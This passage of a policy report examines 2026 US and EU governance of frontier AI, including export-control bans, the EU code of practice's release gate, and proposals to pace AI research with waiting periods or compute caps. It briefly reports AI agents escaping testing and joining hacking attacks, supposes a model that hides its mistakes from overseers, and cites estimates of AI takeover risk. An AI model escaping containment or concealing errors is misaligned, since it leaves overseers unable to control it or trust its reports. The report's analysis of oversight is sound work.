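The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". A company that announced an audit and then skipped it might face a deception case from the FTC, which has pursued companies for breaking their own privacy promises. A promise of "robust" controls would be harder to enforce because it is so vague. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, so any later law might start from practices that six large companies had designed for themselves. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings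 from antitrust law.

### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that would follow up on the accord. A separate order signed on the day of the accord directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

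Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has experience supervising a self-regulatory organization. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let the industry set one up for AI safety and security standards, which would bring back the core of Hassabis's plan. But the SEC has statutory power over brokers, while the director of national intelligence coordinates the country's spy agencies and can't fine an AI company or order it to delay a model.

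The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, which would fall around mid-February 2027. It told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning created no penalty, but the labs knew by then what Commerce could do.

On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. The task force focuses mainly on foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). One of its two leaders is Stanley Woodward, the antitrust official who had offered to meet with labs about their safety cooperation.

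At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies set their deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also agreed to form their internal teams and announce a process for putting controls in place by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has named an auditor, but they will not learn much about the minimum standards unless the companies publish them.

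### What happens if a lab says no

| Mechanism | What the government asks or orders | If a lab refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI testing | Asks for access before release | No legal penalty |
| June 2 executive order | Invites up to 30 days of early access | No penalty in the order |
| Request over GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch to vetted partners | None announced; an export-control letter was a possible next step |
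| Export-control letter | Requires a license before any foreign national uses the model | Fines, and prison for willful violations |
| White House accord | Asks companies to keep promises on controls and audits | No legal penalty |

Only the export-control letter is compulsory, but the possibility of receiving one affects how labs respond to the voluntary measures. A lab deciding whether to give CAISI early access to a model has to consider what Commerce might do if it declines. In the two-lab example, a pact held only if the expected penalty for racing was large enough. Washington can impose a very large penalty, but a lab cannot estimate how likely it is because no one has published what triggers a letter.

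This weakens the deterrent. A fine for releasing an untested model gives a lab a reason to test. But Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours before the launch, and its model was still taken off the market three days after release. Another lab could conclude that careful testing offers little protection. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks if a minor one can get a product withdrawn worldwide.

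### The administration's case and its critics'

Trump argues that strict rules would make the United States lose its lead. The June order credits that lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and at the signing of the accord he said the race, mainly with China, would have "a winner and a loser". Informal methods are also easier to change than a statute. Anthropic changed its safety policy five times in under five months, and Congress could not amend a law that often. A Commerce letter takes effect within hours, and officials can withdraw it as quickly. In the Fable 5 dispute, 18 days passed between the report of a flaw and a new classifier, much less time than most lawsuits take.

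Critics accept much of this but want the power written into law. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argues that applying the standard officials used in June to everyone would essentially halt all new releases, since every lab's safeguards have narrow weaknesses. Tech Policy Press calls export controls a blunt tool. That description fits the Fable 5 case, where officials worried about a bypass that Americans could use as easily as foreigners.

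Unwritten criteria also make it hard to tell whether officials are treating companies equally. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for most of the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labeled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic had challenged him in court and won a ruling, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). In June Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request and could keep serving selected partners. This difference looks like punishment, but officials restricted OpenAI within about two weeks on similar grounds and lifted Anthropic's ban soon after it changed its safeguards, which is what one would expect if they were simply worried about hacking. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile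 truce.

A competitor could also exploit the lack of rules. Amazon builds its own models, but it also has a large stake in Anthropic and later helped review the evidence, and nothing suggests that it acted in bad faith. A less friendly rival, however, now knows that reporting even a minor jailbreak can take a competitor's model offline for weeks. A hold on one lab also leaves the others free to race. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic's customers could switch to GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the work that had alarmed the government.

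Published criteria would reduce these risks, and Anthropic has proposed some with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The criteria would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. A government could use a scale like this, but it would need to set the cutoff itself, since the companies drafting the scale are the ones it would restrict.

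A law could also let Commerce act as quickly as it did with the June letter but set a deadline for justifying the action. Federal judges can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to justify the ban on Fable 5 by June 26.

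## The European code of practice: a voluntary code under a binding law

US officials took Fable 5 off the market using export rules designed for other purposes. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had explicit power over frontier models since August 2, 2026. That power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act describes the duties in general terms, and a code of practice written by independent experts explains how to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act.

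### What the Act requires

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the extra duties.

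These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, with a transitional period for models already on the market. The Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until a year later.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of EU governments, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission by other means. Breaking the code is not itself an offense, so to fine a signatory the Commission would have to show that the company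 broke the Act.

### How the release gate works

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments, and the first four include a release gate.

A company that signs the code first writes down how much risk it will accept. For dangers such as hacking or biological weapons, it sorts models into tiers by what they can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. A company whose model can exploit known software flaws might therefore need to define in advance a tier for models that find unknown ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy left its higher levels largely undefined, whereas the code lets a company leave undefined only the levels beyond the next one.

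Before release, the company assesses the model against these tiers with a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users can get around safeguards. Suppose a company would accept a model that succeeds at 20% of a set of hacking tasks, but thinks its tests might understate the success rate by 5 percentage points. It should then treat a measured score of 15% as the limit.

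The company may go on developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. On paper, this goes further than Hassabis's plan, which controls only release. The company must also estimate when it will reach the next tier, and its report on each model must describe how it has used that model to develop others. A regulator would need this information to track recursive self-improvement.

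| Step | Who decides | What the Commission's AI Office receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set or change the risk tiers | The company | The unredacted text within five business days, with reasons for any change |
| Assess a model | The company, with outside evaluators unless it can justify leaving them out | The results, normally by the release date |
| Proceed or stop | The company | The company's reasons, in the same report |

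The AI Office does not approve a model before release. If it thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the company promptly sends a shorter report with its reasons for the delay. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the regulator receives the full test results. Companies can also withhold material that national security law forbids them to share, which might include results from the classified American hacking tests.

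The main limit on lenient thresholds is that a company's framework must be at least "state of the art". If one lab adopts strict tiers, the AI Office can ask the others why theirs are looser. This works less well if the leading labs all loosen their tiers at about the same time, since their practice largely defines the state of the art. Anthropic withdrew its own pause pledge in February 2026 but remained a signatory to the code, so it is still committed not to proceed with a model whose risk it judges unacceptable, though how much this constrains it depends on what it considers acceptable.

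cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said in October that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The code is more permissive than that, because a company can count its safeguards when it judges the risk. OpenAI could therefore rate Astra "Critical" for hacking, judge the safeguards sufficient and release it without necessarily breaking the code.

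The code gives outside evaluators better terms than many of them have had elsewhere. After release, they get free access to the most capable version on sale and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the company chooses the evaluators, using criteria it publishes.

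### Who signed

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on August 1, 2025. The European Commission's list had 21 in September 2026. The large technology companies on it are Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM. The others are OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Several small firms, such as Accexible, are no longer listed, but the large American signatories remain. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

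Meta refused to sign and had still not signed by September 2026. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper on the second draft in which Meta complained of "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not signatories either. All of these companies still have to follow the Act for models they offer in the EU, but the AI Office has no agreed framework to check their thresholds against.

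### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and can test a model itself if they are insufficient. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with yearly worldwide sales above €500 million, 3% of those sales.

A fine of 3 percent of annual sales equals about 11 days of sales. A lab that expected to earn more than that by releasing a model a month early could treat the fine as a cost of doing business, even if it knew it would be caught. Losing access to the EU market would usually be a larger threat, but a company barred from selling a model there could keep training and using it in California.

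The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data received questions about copyright and transparency.

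In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Officials had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA* reports that the companies' replies arrived on November 24.

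On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. It had not announced any fine or market restriction under these rules.

The legal dispute will largely decide whether the release gate also covers work inside a lab. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at all. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic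 e OpenAI*).

Under that reading, the Commission could punish a lab after a model escaped but could not make it contain its models beforehand. The people Bloomberg cites argue more broadly that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's case also looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was bringing to market that summer, than for the research prototype that took part in the same attack. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal for overseeing labs' internal models, concludes that tools a lab never intends to sell remain largely outside any formal regime. The code commits its signatories to stop developing or using a model internally if the risk is unacceptable. If the courts read the exemption broadly, that commitment will be as voluntary as a company's own policy.

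### How the experts wrote the code

In September 2024 the Commission chose 13 independent experts to draft the code and lead four working groups. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment in plenary sessions, workshops and surveys. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the safety groups.

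Model developers also had their own workshops, which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists as a source of feedback. There was a practical reason for these workshops, since the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, and those companies knew best which tests were feasible. But campaigners and academics who were not present could not challenge a claim that a test was impossible or too expensive.

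In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process and had used them to weaken the rules on advanced AI. The groups relied on interviews and leaked or disclosed lobby papers, according to Euronews (2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies the groups named.

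Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups were also complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access.

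The drafts changed in ways that companies wanted. The third draft, in March 2025, dropped the key performance indicators, which would have made it easier to check whether a company was keeping its promises. It also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks every signatory had to assess to an optional list. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the AI Act feared the Commission was watering it down under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

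The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final version has 10, but the count doesn't show how much substance was lost. The final text drops the separate commitment to use outside evaluators but keeps most of its substance elsewhere in the chapter. The commitment not to retaliate against employees who report risks was weakened more, and non-retaliation is now only one example of a "healthy risk culture". The final text also restored a requirement that a company consider a broad range of possible harms before deciding which ones its model poses.

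EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the code, Dawn reported when it was published in July. The chairs did not directly answer the charge about access. They wrote, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that the text reflected feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and had required "difficult trade-offs" within legal constraints. They called their own text the best framework of its kind in the world. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in June that the Commission had not responded to their concerns about conflicts of interest (Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025)).

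### What the drafts can prove about capture

The drafting record shows that developers had meetings that other participants didn't. It is harder to show whether those meetings changed the text. Meta attacked the second draft and the third was looser, but the US government also lobbied against the code, and the chairs could not require more than the Act allowed. The chairs may have dropped a provision because a company threatened not to sign, because the provision had no legal basis, or because it was a bad idea.

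Comparing lobby papers with drafts can help show whether companies had undue influence. The same campaign groups later did this for another EU proposal in LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*. Suppose the drafters accepted 40 of 100 requests from companies and 20 of 100 from campaign groups. The gap might only mean that companies sent more small technical corrections. A better test would look only at provisions where the two sides asked for opposite changes. If companies won nine of ten such disputes, including some where independent experts had sided with the campaigners, the case for undue influence would be much stronger. Outsiders would need the papers and minutes from the developers' workshops to run this test.

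Even proof that companies influenced the code would not show that the result harmed the public. For example, dropping an indicator that measured the wrong thing would help companies and also improve the code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that companies did not get everything they wanted, but a company can get a text weakened and still reject it.

The code does not obviously give established firms control of entry, the benefit Stigler thought they valued most. Small companies can file simpler reports, and the chairs urged the Commission to keep the extra duties from spreading beyond the most advanced models as training grows cheaper. Any influence firms had over the code would more likely have produced weak thresholds that suited those already at the frontier.

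Drafting ended in July 2025, but companies can still influence how officials apply the code. Signatories sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. The chairs who led the drafting wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to pay technical experts much more than usual. Without enough of those experts, officials would depend on the labs to explain whether the labs' own thresholds are strict enough.

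## Waiting periods and capability thresholds: the proposals for a US pacing law

Under the European code, a company must report how it has used each model to build others, but it can start using a model this way as soon as it judges the risk acceptable. In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei proposes a US law requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model in research on its successors. Anthropic is already experimenting with a 14-day wait on its own.

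### Anthropic's 14 days

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Security and safety research is exempt if Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

The wait gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If a new model that has learned to hide its mistakes starts writing its successor's training code on its first day, the successor may end up doing the same before anyone notices.

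Amodei also says in the essay that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data. Smaller research projects continued. He says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its security and safety work falls short in January.

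Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to the plan, says releases will resume when Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. It has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and now trains its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few employees can reach.

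Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all this as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore drop the 14-day rule more easily than it dropped its 2023 pause pledge.

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that its chief executive, Amodei, recommends for everyone. He defends it by arguing that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. A lab that waits alone also loses time to its competitors. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

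Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for embedded evaluators, which OpenAI quickly promised to match. It is less likely to work for a waiting period, which delays a lab's main product. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

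### How much a wait slows the next model

A simple calculation shows what the length of the wait changes. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of research with the current model, and the new model does the same work s times as fast. During a wait of W days, researchers use the current model and finish W days' worth of the work. They then do the rest with the new one. The time from one model to the next is

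W + (120 − W)/s days.

| Wait | New model works twice as fast | New model works five times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 days | 24 days |
| 14 days | 67 days | About 35 days |
| 60 days | 90 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 105 days | 96 days |

If the new model is twice as fast, Anthropic's wait adds only a week to the cycle, and a 60-day wait adds a month. If it is five times as fast, the same waits add 11 and 48 days. The rule therefore causes little delay if AI is a mediocre researcher and more if it is a very good one, which is when a slowdown is most useful. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will amount to much has little reason to oppose the rule.

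In this example, the cycle can't be shorter than the wait, however fast the new model is. A lab could complete at most about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. Nobody expects 26 generations of frontier models in a year soon, so the 14-day wait would serve more as practice than as a limit on the pace of development.

But the floor holds only while the older model needs longer than the wait to do the work. If the older model became good enough to finish the 120 days of work in 40, a lab could build the successor without using the new model, and the cycle would fall to 40 days despite a 60-day wait. The wait would still slow the lab, since a new model twice as fast would have finished in 20 days. One remedy is a freeze, which bars labs from doing AI research with any model above a fixed level of ability, however old the model is.

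The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would with none. The table instead compares a new model with the one before it, so a new model that doubled the speed of research again would be a much bigger step than anything METR measured.

Two groups have estimated the effect of a waiting period using a more detailed model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the lab loses time in every generation. In the table's terms, losing 30 days in each of four generations adds up to 120 days.

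The AI Futures Project's own figures are close to these. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. He warns that all these estimates are very uncertain. Both groups use the same model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

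Lifland calculates that the six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The extra time for security and alignment work could still be worthwhile.

In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period he proposed would delay those capabilities by less than a year. A full year's delay would require a much longer waiting period or some other restriction.

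### When the clock starts, and who checks

A statute would need to define which models must wait. Amodei's version applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If a regulator compared each model only with the one just before it, a lab could improve in small steps and never have to wait. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, so a law with this gap would achieve less than Lifland's estimates.

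annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post published before Amodei's essay, suggests a better comparison. A family of models would have to wait as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Ten improvements of 5% would then count as one large improvement. A minimum level of ability would exempt harmless models.

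The post also proposes starting the waiting period when a developer sends an auditor a hash of each version it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and any change to the weights produces a different one. The auditor could later check that the version in use matched the hash on file, without ever holding the model. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of one version to respond to a specific incident.

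In this scheme, a developer may use a waiting model only to test that model's safety. Anthropic's exemption is broader and lets its staff use the new model for safety research in general. If they used it to build a tool that catches errors in training data, the tool would make the next model safer but probably also more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to publish their safety research. A lab would then gain little by disguising capabilities work as safety work, since competitors could read the results. However, publication would also reveal useful methods to developers not subject to US law.

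The hash can't show whether a lab is secretly using the new model on computers that auditors don't monitor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regulators therefore need audited records of all the lab's computing, even for a rule that isn't about computing power. At Anthropic, METR's team might notice a breach, but the company alone decides whether a model must wait and whether it is safe to use.

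The penalty would have to outweigh the time a lab saves by cheating. In the example where the new model is five times as fast, skipping a 60-day wait saves 48 days. If inspectors caught 40% of such breaches, a regulator would have to stop the lab's work for more than 120 days for each breach they caught (48 divided by 0.4) before the lab could expect to lose time by cheating.

### The rest of Amodei's outline

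The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei offers for a federal law. The law would cover companies at or near the frontier and exempt smaller ones. He also wants every such company to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic does. The other three principles would give the government more control over training and internal use than any American law does now:

- Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents.
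- Government agencies or licensed private testers would have to test the models for risks in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds. It could stop a lab from training or deploying a model that had crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security.

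Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. This seems to be a response to the Commerce Department's June letter. Lifland thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so new, but he would still rather the government make them than the companies.

Dean Ball would shield certified developers from lawsuits, but Amodei would keep existing liability, so a company that obeyed the safety law could still owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei's two positions would leave Anthropic with less of the protection that large companies usually seek from federal regulation.

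Mowshowitz supports most of the outline but doubts that it would constrain companies. He can't see how a requirement for risk reports could stop a determined company from complying only on paper, and he cites the separate framework that Anthropic wrote for California's regulators. The major labs also test their models already, so a testing requirement changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

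The thresholds are the least finished part, and Amodei gives no values for them. An agency would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic had over its biology threshold, but with less information. A company with billions of dollars at stake would probably argue that the test was wrong.

### Thresholds or a cap on computing power

The main alternative to capability thresholds is a cap on the computing power a lab may use to make its models more capable. Amodei prefers thresholds, which fits his view that the danger depends largely on how carefully a company builds AI. If two labs train equally capable models but only one can protect its model from theft, under a threshold the regulator stops only the lab that can't. A cap slows both, and neither gains anything by improving its security.

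The AI Futures Project made a similar argument in August, when it called a limit on risk the best regime in theory. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit such as 1% a month. The group based that figure on a scenario in which full-speed development carried a 75% chance of takeover. In that scenario, careful regulation would lower the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and three companies would share the remaining risk. The group acknowledged that 1% a month is enormous compared with the risk American aviation rules allow, which is at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

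The group also warned that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe. Officials could punish a company they disliked, and it would be hard to prove bias in a judgment about risk. A cap on computing power would apply equally to every company, and a breach would be easier to prove. By December, Lifland was arguing that caps are the better choice for now.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a cap could work. A lab would log who ran each job on its chips and how much computing the job used. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, so it could recover some of the cost by selling more use of its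 existing models.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. That is roughly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. The estimate is rough, and it depends on a distinction between capabilities work and other work that Larsen and Dean admit they can't define precisely. For example, a company could train on saved customer conversations, so that serving customers also improved its next model. Larsen and Dean would count any such use as capabilities work, but an auditor would have to detect it.

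A cap slows research as soon as it takes effect, whereas a wait has little effect until models can do research quickly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps similar to waits or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, but would push for one alone if it were much easier to enact. This is sensible, particularly because the same audited records could support both policies.

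### The proposals compared

The AI Futures Project proposed a much longer waiting period than Amodei did. Companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would probably get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give other people time to find its flaws. The group also proposed a stopgap pause, which the government could enforce by making labs use all their computing power to serve customers.

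The table compares the proposals. They all cover only frontier developers.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who sets the rule | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's wait | A new model is much more capable than earlier ones | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | Not a set fine; his outline relies on powers to block models |
| Amodei's thresholds | A model crosses a capability level without adequate safety and security | An agency such as CAISI | The agency blocks training or deployment |
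| Nine-month rule | A company uses AI in AI research | The federal government | Left open |
| Compute cap | None; it applies all the time | Companies at first, then possibly the government | Reputation, until there is a law |
| Limit on risk | Assessors' estimate exceeds the limit | The government, using outside assessors | Left open |

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI also wants common safety standards. The strength of a flexible limit depends on who can change it, since it would slow nobody if the labs could raise it together whenever they approached it.

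Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar back a bill to ban superintelligence. A ban is a capability threshold that no amount of safety work lets a company cross. It would be simpler to explain than Amodei's thresholds, but an inspector would still need a definition that applies before the forbidden system exists. A rule that banned only the final system would let labs race until they had almost built it. If the aim is to preserve time for safety work, limits on earlier models matter more.

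Lifland would go further than Amodei and pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. The pause is meant to show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

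### Would a US law let China overtake?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, so they would lose some of this help if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

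Holding back releases would give Chinese labs fewer new models to learn from while American research continued. Anthropic's pause on general releases works this way, whereas its 14-day wait slows research. A law that required only a wait would use up some of the American lead. If a 60-day wait delayed American progress by four months and Chinese labs did not slow down, a six-month lead would shrink to two months. ChinaTalk's evidence suggests this pessimistic case is unlikely. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and limit China's remote access to data centers.

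### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Amodei's outline isn't yet a bill, and any bill would have to get past a president who opposes binding rules on AI. Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. If every Democrat voted for a pacing bill, it would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Wiblin thinks this is possible because Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pressed for action on AI.

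Overriding a veto is much harder because it takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes at today's level of concern, although he cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. Voters who agree may still care more about other issues when they vote.

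Congress could attach a narrower rule to a bill that has to pass, such as one that funds the government, so that Trump could block it only by vetoing the whole bill. Leaders of both parties use this method, but it suits short provisions better than a new agency with power over training runs. A provision setting a fixed waiting period would be short enough, but a system of capability thresholds would need staff, tests and procedures for appeals.

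Wiblin expects more support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and stopping the theft of model weights. He suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Lawmakers who want to keep American technology from China could vote for this without endorsing a slowdown, but it would still delay training at companies that had not met the standard. How much it slowed the labs would depend on how strict the standard was. RAND judged that no one can yet reliably keep out the most capable state hackers, so a law that required companies to do so would amount to a pause of unknown length. A weaker standard might stop only the labs with the poorest security.

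## Who gains from pacing rules: testing the charge of regulatory capture

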